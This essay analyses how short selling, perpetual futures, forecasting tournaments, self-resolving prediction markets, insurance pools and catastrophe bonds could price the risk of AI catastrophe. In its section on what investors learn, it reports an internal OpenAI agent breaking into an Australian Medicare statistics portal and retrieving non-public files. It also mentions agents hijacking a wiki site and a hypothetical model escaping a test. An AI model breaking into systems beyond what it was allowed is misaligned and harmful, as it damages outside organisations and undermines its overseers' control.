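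A second surge came in May. The investor Anthony Showalter argued for shorting VCX, a trade he called a "wrapper-math short". He estimated that its assets were worth $46 a share on aggressive assumptions and $76.55 in a "dream scenario" (Sri, 2026, *VCX Heading For 50% Crash?*). His argument used a price of about $191, but VCX closed at $276 on the day he published it (AlphaQuery, 2026, *Fundrise Innovation Fund, LLC (VCX)*). A trader who had shorted at the previous close of $190.50 had lost 45% after one trading day. By 2 July the price was $77.56 (FinancialContent, 2026, *Fundrise Innovation Fund, LLC Common Shares of Limited Liability Company*), and the same trade had gained 59%. But a trader who had shorted one and a half times their capital would have received a margin call at about $244 and missed the fall.

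### Borrowing fees and reported losses

Published short-interest data count the shares sold short but not the fee for borrowing them, and no reliable figure for VCX's fee seems to be public. For comparison, borrowing shares of Destiny Tech100 cost 160% a year in April 2024, according to Secfi's *Sometimes you can't fix stupid* (2024), which cites the broker Interactive Brokers. By late March 2026 the fee had fallen to the mid-single digits, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) jumps 22% as premium-driven fund trading and short positioning* (2026).

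The fee depends on the current share price, so a short seller pays more when the bet is going badly. Reported closes suggest VCX averaged roughly $80 over the eight months. At 160% a year, the fee would have come to about $85 a share, more than the $61.70 gain. The trader with the 11.3% position would have survived the squeeze but still lost about 3.5% of their capital. At 5% a year, the fee would have been less than $3 a share.

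A short seller who keeps a position open can be right about the premium and still gain little. Shares in Destiny Tech100 cost $32.26 in April 2024. Their premium over net asset value shrank over the next two years, but the net asset value rose so much that the shares still cost $29.35. Shorting them over that period would have gained 9% before fees.

No short seller appears to have published a loss on VCX. Only 114,082 shares were sold short as of 31 March, according to Equibles' *VCX · Fundrise Innovation Fund, LLC · Short Interest* (2026), which suggests that few people made the bet near the peak. Those shares were worth about $20 million at the 27 March close, when the whole fund had a market value of slightly more than $6 billion. Fear of margin calls could explain the low number, but so could a shortage of shares to borrow, since most holders were under a lock-up.

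Shorting can pay well when the price falls soon after the bet. Short sellers of SpaceX had an estimated $15.5 billion of paper profit about five weeks after its listing, according to Reuters' *Short sellers notch US$15.5 billion profit as SpaceX shares slide* (2026). They would collect it only if they bought the shares back before the price recovered.

### Who can force whom out

Perpetual futures make liquidation faster, because the exchange closes positions automatically and trading never stops. With fivefold leverage, on an exchange that requires margin of 5% of the position's current value, a short position closes after a rise of about 14% and a long one after a fall of about 16%. If perpetuals on Anthropic followed its share price, a trader who bought at that leverage at the first-day close of $97.17 would have been liquidated by 25 November, when the shares touched $73.85. Eight days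 later they closed at $121.04. A trader who went short at the close on 27 November would have been liquidated on the next trading day, when the shares rose 15.9%.

Funding payments can have the same effect without any change in price. On the weekend that Protos described, holders of long positions in the Anthropic perpetual paid more than 15% of their position in funding over 48 hours. At fivefold leverage, that is more than three-quarters of the deposit, enough to bring the margin below the 5% minimum.

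| Trader | Who can end the bet early | Why | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller of shares | Broker or share lender | Margin too low, or the lender wants the shares back | No limit |
| Leveraged holder of a perpetual | Exchange | Margin too low after a price change or funding payments | Usually the deposit |
| Hedge fund | Clients, creditors or the trader's own boss | Poor results | Clients' money, and more if the fund borrows |
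| Buyer of a put option, paid in full | Nobody | – | Price of the option |
| Buyer of an event contract, paid in full | Nobody | – | Price of the contract |

The table includes the trader's boss because, as Shleifer and Vishny note, a manager who doubts a subordinate may close a losing position before anyone knows whether the bet was right.

The buyer of an event contract pays in full and locks up the money until resolution, so the position itself can't trigger a forced sale. But a buyer who borrowed the money, or manages it for clients who want it back, may still have to sell early at whatever price the market offers.

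### Remedies and what they cost

A fund can sometimes avoid forced sales, because clients often withdraw with a delay and a fund with many unrelated bets won't lose on all of them at once. Shleifer and Vishny accept both objections to their model when losses are moderate. But they reply that creditors usually demand immediate repayment when collateral falls close to the value of the debt, and that traders may sell voluntarily because they fear later withdrawals. Diversification also helps little with a bet on safety, because there are so few developers to short.

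A fund can forbid withdrawals for a time. Shleifer and Vishny mention hedge funds with lock-ups of one to three years, and say these are rare because clients fear being stuck with a bad manager. Even three years is short for a bet on a rare accident. If the accident has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is an 86% chance that it won't have happened by the end of a three-year lock-up. A lock-up on clients also doesn't prevent a broker from making a margin call.

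Permanent capital removes the deadline. Closed-end funds have such capital, but few investors accept the risk of having to sell their shares at a discount. In 1993, closed-end funds held $20.1 billion of American shares, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. Wealthy traders can use their own money, but the sums are small compared with the value of a developer worth more than a trillion dollars.

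Keeping a large cash reserve is simpler. In the VCX example, almost nine-tenths of the trader's capital served only to keep the bet open. That reserve could earn interest, but the trader put much less downward pressure on the price than their confidence justified.

A trader can cap the loss by buying a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. The owner profits from a fall without borrowing shares or posting margin. The option costs more when the share price is more volatile. AlphaQuery put VCX's volatility at 221% a year in May. At that volatility, the standard Black–Scholes formula values an eight-month put at about $48 when the share price and the fixed sale price are both $76. If the share ends at $14.30, the option pays $61.70, a gain of 28% on its cost. To match the short seller's 9% gain on capital, the trader would have to spend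 about a third of their capital on options, and would lose that third if VCX ended above $76.

An option also expires, and one that expired on 11 May, when VCX closed at $276, would have been worthless. By buying an option, the trader would have avoided the risk of a margin call but might have chosen the wrong expiry date.

Finally, new traders might arrive when others have to leave. Shleifer and Vishny concede that enough newcomers with money to invest could stop the price from moving further from the asset's value. They doubt that this happens often in extreme cases, because most specialists in the market have already invested and outsiders lack the knowledge or the reputation to replace them. VCX partly fits this account. Traders had shorted ten times as many shares by mid-August as at the end of March, but by then the price had fallen by more than 80% from its March close of $173.

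### Waiting for other traders

Even a trader with permanent capital may prefer to wait because of synchronisation risk, the risk of betting against a wrong price too long before other informed traders do. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier examine this risk in two papers (2002, 2003). In the lecture notes *Limits of Arbitrage*, Franzoni (2026) recommends reading them alongside Shleifer and Vishny.

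In some models of arbitrage, no single trader has enough money to correct the price, so it changes only when enough of them act. Traders discover the error one after another, and none of them knows how many others have noticed it. Acting early is expensive, either because holding the position costs money or because the price keeps rising. Each trader therefore waits until others seem likely to act. The price can stay wrong long after every informed trader has noticed the error, even if no client or lender forces anyone to close a position.

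Borrowing fees can make it rational to wait before shorting. Suppose a share is worth a fifth of its price, and a trader expects others to start selling in six months. If the borrowing fee is 160% a year and the price doesn't change before then, shorting today will cost 80% of the share's price in fees, which equals the gain from the correction. Shorting after five months will cost only 13%. If every trader reasons this way, nobody shorts the share for five months.

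A public event can end the waiting by giving traders a shared time to act. Citron's report may have done this on 26 March, when VCX fell 31%. The end of the lock-up could also have done it, because everyone knew the date. Citron warned that holders would then "all be looking at the same exit at the same time", according to Benzinga's *VCX Stock Crashes Nearly 50% As Citron Drops Brutal Short Call* (2026).

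Short selling did increase around that date after Fundrise moved it to August. The number of shares sold short rose from 722,703 at the end of July to 1,193,778 on 14 August, then fell to 528,310 by the end of the month, according to Equibles. The fall supports Jorge's suggestion that short sellers were buying shares back when the price jumped 19% on 17 August, although figures published twice a month cannot show who bought that day. Traders who take the same position at about the same time can also move the price against one another when they close it.

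A bet on safety often has no date around which traders can coordinate. An engineer who believes a developer's next model is dangerous doesn't know when others will find out, or whether they will before an accident. Publishing the evidence could attract other traders, as a short seller's report does, but an employee may be unable to publish it without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can publish what they know, but they still have to persuade people who can't check whether the danger is real.

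## When the true value is never observed

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, everyone learns the asset's true value at date 3, so a specialist who still has money then makes a profit. A bet on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe has no such date. After ten years without a catastrophe, a trader who put the chance at 1% per year and one who put it at 0.1% can both claim to have been right, and if a catastrophe did cause extinction, nobody would be left to settle the disagreement.

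### Learning from years without a catastrophe

Suppose a developer's hazard rate is either 1% or 0.1% per year, and an investor considers the two equally likely. With 6% growth and a 10% required return, the earlier valuation formula gives a value of 80 at the higher rate and 97.6 at the lower one, so it matters to shareholders which rate is correct.

A quiet year, meaning one without a catastrophe, has a probability of 99% at the higher hazard and 99.9% at the lower. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower hazard by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. After ten quiet years, the investor's confidence in the lower hazard has risen from 50% to 52%. The number of years n needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is

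n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331.

A single catastrophe would multiply the odds in favour of the higher hazard by ten, which cancels about 254 quiet years.

Ten developers accumulate ten developer-years per calendar year. If their risks were independent, 33 calendar years would be enough. But developers use similar training methods, and the same undetected flaw could cause a catastrophe at all of them at once. If half of each developer's hazard h comes from such a shared cause, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5h + 10 × 0.5h, or 5.5h. A year without a catastrophe at any of the ten then provides about as much evidence as 5.5 independent developer-years.

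| Part of each developer's hazard due to a shared cause | Calendar years to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Half | 60 |
| Nine-tenths | 175 |
| All | 331 |

These figures are based on a constant hazard. But developers release more capable models every few months, so a quiet decade with weak models would reveal little about the danger of strong ones.

### What clients can infer from losses

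Suppose clients who can judge a specialist only by results start out 80% confident that the specialist is skilled. A skilled specialist has a 40% chance of losing money in a given year, and an unskilled one has an 80% chance. Because an unskilled specialist is twice as likely to lose money, each losing year halves the odds that this one is skilled. The odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1 after the first losing year and to 1:1, or 50%, after the second.

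| Losses in a row | Clients' trust | Chance that a skilled specialist has this record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 33% | 6% |

Even clients who update their trust correctly and leave when it falls to 50% will abandon about one in six skilled specialists after only two years.

Clients find it harder to judge a specialist who bets on a rare accident. If the accident has a 5% chance per year, a specialist who is right about it loses money in 95% of years, and one who is wrong because the developer is perfectly safe loses money every year. Clients who understood this would still have 71% trust after ten losing years in a row, while clients who applied the usual standard would have less than 1%. But the clients who understood would have learned almost nothing in that time, and an unskilled specialist could have collected fees from them throughout.

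A manager who makes the opposite bet, that no accident will happen, makes money in 95% of years, even if the manager has badly underestimated the danger. Clients who apply the usual standard triple their odds that the manager is skilled after each gain, so three gains in a row raise their trust from 80% to 99%. Clients who judge by short records will therefore tend to move money towards managers who bet that catastrophes won't happen.

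### Prices that follow other people's opinions

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. To win, contestants ignore their own taste and guess what the others will pick, knowing that the others are guessing too.

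Someone who plans to sell a developer's shares in a year has to guess how dangerous next year's buyers will think the developer is, because the seller's profit depends on it. A final payment would limit the guessing, because the last buyer would care only about the payment, and earlier buyers would have to forecast what the last one would pay. But the catastrophic part of a developer's risk may never produce such a payment.

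Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that the chance to resell can push a price above what any investor thinks the asset is worth. For example, two groups of investors might both value a developer's shares at $100. Next year the developer will publish safety tests with two equally likely results, A and B, which the groups interpret in opposite ways. After A, the first group will value the shares at $120 and the second at $80. After B, the valuations will be the other way round. An owner can therefore sell for $120 to the more optimistic group after either result. If we ignore interest, both groups will pay $120 today, and $20 of that is the value of the option to resell.

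If the tests revealed the true value, the groups would agree afterwards and the option would be worth nothing. Harrison and Kreps also assume that nobody can sell short, so pessimists cannot push the price back down.

Franklin Allen, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2006) found that prices can also give too much weight to public information. Suppose a developer's shares are really worth $80. Its published documents suggest $100, and each trader also has a private clue to the value. These clues average $80, so if traders trust both sources equally, their average estimate is $90.

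Now suppose they must sell to other traders before anyone learns the true value. Each trader knows that all the others have read the same documents, but doesn't know their private clues. The average forecast of the average estimate is therefore halfway between $100 and $90, or $95. One more round of resale raises it to $97.50. The more often the shares change hands before the true value is known, the closer the price gets to the public figure. The bias towards public information remains when traders also learn from the price.

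On this theory, a developer's share price depends too much on its prospectus and press releases and too little on what its engineers know. Neither model measures these effects in any actual developer's share price.

### Events that give partial answers

Events short of a catastrophe can partly correct prices. Developers report profits, courts rule on lawsuits and governments withdraw models, and a trader who ignored such events would soon lose money.

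Some evidence of this correction comes from Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory in the 2024 American election. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares price movements in that contract, using other researchers' transaction data. The price rose 11 cents after the June debate between Trump and Joe Biden, but only 2 cents of that rise remained four hours later. It also rose 11 cents after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, and the full rise remained four hours later. Traders apparently distinguished between the two events. But a price that holds for four hours shows only that traders have not changed their minds, although in this market the election eventually revealed the outcome. Nechepurenko also argues that a published probability can become a focal point, a number that people coordinate around because they know others have seen it, which is close to Keynes's competition.

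Investors could learn about the risk of catastrophe much faster by also counting serious but smaller incidents, such as a model escaping a test and damaging outside systems. If there are a hundred of these for every catastrophe, a 1% annual hazard of catastrophe means about one serious incident per developer per year, and a 0.1% hazard means one per decade. Then 3.3 developer-years without a serious incident would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower hazard, compared with 331 developer-years without a catastrophe. This result depends on the assumed ratio of a hundred to one, which nobody can measure until several catastrophes have happened. Investors would also have to hear about the incidents.

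### Who decides what investors learn

OpenAI's Medicare incident shows how long this can take. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and a report by Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give the following dates:

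- **18 June** (19 June in Australia): the agent breaks into the portal.
- **By 12 August**: OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September**: OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, whose staff find the message the next day.
- **15 September**: the agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline.
- **16 September**: OpenAI publishes six reports of misaligned models under a new disclosure framework, apparently without mentioning this incident.
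- **Later in September**: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public at the UN General Assembly.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's disclosure framework has a slower track for incidents that affect outside organisations. Some delay is reasonable, because announcing a flaw before its owner has repaired it invites others to exploit it. The Australian side also wanted control over the timing, and the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent.

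An event study of prices around 18 June would find no reaction to this incident, because investors did not know about it. An investor counting quiet months that summer would have wrongly included June. If developers disclose only half of their serious incidents, the 3.3 developer-years in the example above become 6.7. If nobody knows what fraction they disclose, an investor cannot tell how much evidence a quiet year provides.

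Employees could supply some of the missing information, but they risk their jobs. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). The public did not know what they had shared, but Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, so it may have had nothing to do with safety incidents. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote on X that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect the latter group.

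Outsiders sometimes reveal AI developers' safety incidents, so Fortune's summary of Nolan's article slightly overstates the case in saying that developers alone decide, for now, what the public learns about these incidents. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, which the company had reportedly known for months, and California's attorney general has since issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena. But outside discoveries and subpoenas usually come long after the event, and until then traders rely on a published record that is largely the developer's own.

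### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If prices and incident records provide so little information, another option is to ask well-informed people directly and give them reasons to think carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. They included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years.

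In a post written with the institute, Hadshar describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote down its main arguments. The institute offered prizes for good written reasoning, so participants gained by persuading others as well as by being accurate.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

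| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Experts on AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | Experts on AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Years without an AI catastrophe would barely help to decide between these groups. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 97.9% probability of reaching 2100 without one, and the experts' implies 88%. That outcome would therefore favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to 1. Someone who gave both groups equal credence in 2022 would then be 53% confident in the superforecasters.

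Discussion did not settle the question either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

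In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants offered simpler explanations for the lack of agreement. One doubted that written comment threads suited such complex arguments. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems would have hindered agreement even on questions with early answers, so the tournament does not separate their effect from that of having no outcome.

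The wording of a question can also greatly affect the answers when no result corrects them. One commenter pointed out that in a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimated the risk of extinction as about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, but the tournament had not tested this.

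### Judging forecasts without the final outcome

One substitute for the final outcome is a short-dated proxy, a question that resolves early and might show whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6%. But across all topics the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

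Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. The proxies still have some value, because the experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to take their expectations of rapid progress seriously. But someone can expect rapid progress and still think a catastrophe unlikely, so the record doesn't show which group is right about the danger.

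#### Conditional questions

Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, can help to locate the source of a disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so different expectations about when such AI will arrive seem to explain only a small part of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the first figures were for extinction caused by AI and the later question was about extinction from any cause.

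Traders can also bet on conditional questions, with refunds if the condition is not met. The prices are easy to mistake for the effect of the condition. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and developers pause training for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A dangerous model causes an accident 20% of the time without a pause and 10% of the time with one, while safe models never do. A pause halves the risk from a dangerous model, but the chance of an accident is 4.7% if there is a pause and 0.5% if there isn't, because developers are much more likely to pause for a dangerous model.

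#### Reciprocal scoring

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. Those whose predictions were closest scored highest. The institute could therefore reward participants within months, even on questions about 2100.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. These lower estimates deserve extra weight if high scorers are also more accurate about the distant future. Hadshar notes that reciprocal scores are correlated with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones.

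Reciprocal scoring is a beauty contest by design, in which forecasters are scored on how well they predict what others will say. It rewards accuracy only if thinking carefully about the truth is the best way to make that prediction. Superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which lowered their scores but doesn't mean they are wrong about AI.

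### Markets that pay without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs to learn the answer. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, has some private information and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
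3. The last few traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else receives a payment, or owes one, depending on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final report.

If the previous report was p, the trader's own report is q and the final report is r, the payment is

r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

Suppose the previous report was 30% and a trader raises it to 40%. If the final report is 50%, the formula gives 0.067, which is $67 if the organiser pays $1,000 per unit. If the final report is 30%, the trader loses $22. The organiser can pay traders before the outcome is known, even if the question is about extinction.

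The last trader has seen more information than anyone before them, so their forecast is the best available stand-in for the truth. But earlier traders can influence that forecast. The formula pays a trader more when they and the last trader are both close to certain, so traders are tempted to exaggerate to make later traders more confident. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that exaggerating is no longer worthwhile if enough other traders, each with new information, report between that trader and the last one.

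The number of later traders needed depends on what the traders know. If each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, the proof guarantees that with 149 later traders, a trader's belief will differ by less than one percentage point from the final report that trader expects. If the clues are right 80% of the time, 21 are enough. If the organiser knows exactly which clues traders could have received, the formula for strict honesty requires only six in either case.

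Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. In another equilibrium, everyone reports the same number regardless of what they know and earns nothing. In a third, everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no".

The proof also relies on assumptions that fit AI catastrophes poorly. Traders must be rational and indifferent to risk, and they must start from the same beliefs about how their information relates to the truth. In theory, such traders end up agreeing if they keep exchanging forecasts, but the tournament's participants still disagreed after doing so for months.

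Traders' clues must also be independent of one another, given the true answer. If a hundred traders have all read the same OpenAI report, its errors affect every forecast, including the last one, so the market cannot correct them.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more critical of a simpler design, an ordinary prediction market that pays out at its own final price. It calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. In one case, researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, but the replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The traders had expected payment based on the replication results, so the case does not show how people behave when they know that only the price will count.

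Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design with real traders, and they call such tests the most important next step. They propose including questions whose answers will become known, so that the final report can be compared directly with the truth. Even if the design does well on such questions, it may still not work for a catastrophe about which nobody has much private information.

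## Insurance pools and catastrophe bonds that would have to price the risk

An insurer must price a risk in advance, and it loses money on average if the price is too low. A premium for cover against AI catastrophes would therefore price the risk more directly than a share or a fund can. Insurers have sold very little of this cover so far.

### What developers can buy in late 2026

Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is about 0.04% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or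 expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

A developer with that much cash hardly needs $50 million of protection. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell policies to the big developers partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and accepted some of it. A developer may pay extra for this reassurance, so its premium is a poor guide to the chance of an accident.

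Most AI risk that insurers already carry has no separate price. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of it is "silent", meaning that it is covered by general policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. If a factory's liability policy covers injuries caused by an AI-controlled robot, the premium reflects the insurer's view of the whole factory. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, used insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that specialised policies cover particular problems, such as a model that becomes less accurate over time. They consider the hardest new problem to be a fault in one model that many policyholders use. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, an Aon executive said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company,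 but not thousands of simultaneous claims.

Insurers have begun to remove silent cover for generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for the technology. One excludes bodily injury as well as harms such as defamation, and another excludes only the latter. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to, and AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to do so. The broker Marsh has told insurers that if they impose such exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

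Policies written specifically for AI have gaps too. Bloomberg Law notes that some exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Yet Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do.

No catastrophe bond or mutual insurer for the behaviour of AI models appears to exist. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that insurers have considered bonds that would provide up to $1 billion of cover for data centres, but mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* describes a planned fund with a target return of more than 15% a year for taking on similar risks. Neither the price of the bonds nor the return on the fund would measure how dangerous the models inside the data centres are.

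### From expected losses to a premium

An insurance premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and a return for whoever supplies the money to pay large claims. If five developers form a pool and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a $10 billion accident, the pool's expected loss is $500 million a year, or $100 million per developer.

The hundred-company pool described at the start could expect one claim a year and pay it from that year's contributions. The developers' pool would have an accident about once in twenty years and would need twenty years of contributions to pay for it, so someone has to provide $10 billion on the first day. If investors provide it and want an average return of 8% above Treasury bills after losses, the pool has to collect $800 million a year on top of the expected loss of $500 million. Premiums then total $1.3 billion a year before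 expenses, and the expected loss is only 38% of that.

An outsider could learn something about AI risk from such a premium if the contract covered only AI accidents, each developer had its own published price, and the sellers stood to lose their own money. The outsider would still need to subtract the investors' return, which could be larger than the expected loss.

The pool also has to estimate losses without much history. Reported AI incidents grew 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to a study described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Part of this growth comes from wider use of AI and better reporting, so an insurer can't use it to measure how much more dangerous each model has become. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using safety test results in place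 of old claims. It argues that claims data become outdated too quickly because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme. Once a year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what they would owe. The estimated losses from one such attack, on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. A similar exercise for AI could improve estimates of how much a given accident would cost. But premiums also depend on how likely the accident is, which insurers don't have to estimate in this exercise.

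### A catastrophe bond, step by step

A catastrophe bond is a way to get the money for large claims from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. Suppose a developer wants $400 million of cover for three years:

1. The developer, called the sponsor, sets up a separate company that exists only for this deal. Investors buy $400 million of bonds from it.
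2. The company puts the money into Treasury bills that pay 4%. This is the collateral.
3. The developer pays the company 3% of the $400 million each year, or $12 million. Together with the interest on the bills, investors receive a coupon of 7%, or $28 million.
4. If the event defined as the trigger happens, the company pays out some or all of the collateral, and investors lose that part of their principal.
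5. If it doesn't happen, investors get their $400 million back after three years.

A catastrophe bond's collateral is set aside in advance, so the insurer's bankruptcy can't make the cover fail. This protection is expensive because each dollar of collateral backs only one bond, whereas an ordinary insurer can use the same dollar of capital to back promises against many unrelated risks. According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

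### What a 3% spread reveals

The 3% that the developer pays is the spread, the part of the coupon above the safe interest rate. It depends on two things:

spread = multiple × expected loss,

where the expected loss is the yearly chance of the trigger times the share of principal lost, and the multiple is how much investors want per dollar of expected loss. With a 1% chance of total loss and a multiple of 3, the spread is 3%. Someone who sees only the spread can't work back to the probability:

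| Multiple that investors want | Chance of total loss implied by a 3% spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

AI Frontiers cites market data showing that spreads have been roughly 2 to 5 times expected losses, with higher multiples for new or poorly understood risks. At 2 to 5 times, a 3% spread would fit any trigger probability from 0.6% to 1.5% if investors lost all their principal, or from 1.2% to 3% if they lost half.

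Investors might want a higher multiple of expected loss for an AI bond than for a hurricane bond. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI accident big enough to trigger the bond would probably lower AI shares at the same time. If a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to investors after the accident, they need a spread of 1.5% to accept a 1% chance of loss, before any reward for uncertainty. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but swings in sentiment make short selling dangerous.

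For its own estimate, AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount, which gives a spread of 10% to 14%, or a multiple of 5 to 7 in the formula above. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Someone has to assume the 2% before the sale, so the resulting price is not evidence that the true risk is 2%.

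An opposite bias arises because investors who think the spread is too low can decline to buy the bond but can't easily short it. Investors held a record $136 billion of catastrophe bonds and similar securities last year, according to The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. A $400 million bond needs only 0.3% of that money, so it could sell at a 3% spread even if everyone else thought 10% was right.

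AI Frontiers argues that a failed sale would also be informative, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But a sale might equally fail because investors did not know how to judge the risk.

Comparisons between developers would be more useful than any single price. Suppose two developers sell bonds with the same trigger, size and length, one at a spread of 3% and the other at 6%. If investors want the same multiple of expected loss from both, they think the second developer is twice as likely to cause the accident, whatever that multiple is. The comparison fails if investors charge the second developer more only because it is more secretive.

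### Choosing the trigger

The bond's price also depends on what triggers payment. AI Frontiers discusses three kinds of trigger, which differ in basis risk, the gap between the payment and the actual loss.

| Trigger | Who can check it | How someone could game it | How the payment can miss the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set sum | Everyone, after the ruling | The developer defends itself less vigorously because investors will pay | It matches the award but comes years late, and harm without legal liability earns nothing |
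| A measured event, such as a model breaking into a set number of outside computers | Often only the developer at first | The developer hides the event or reports it selectively | A harmless break-in can pay in full, and a costly accident of another kind pays nothing |
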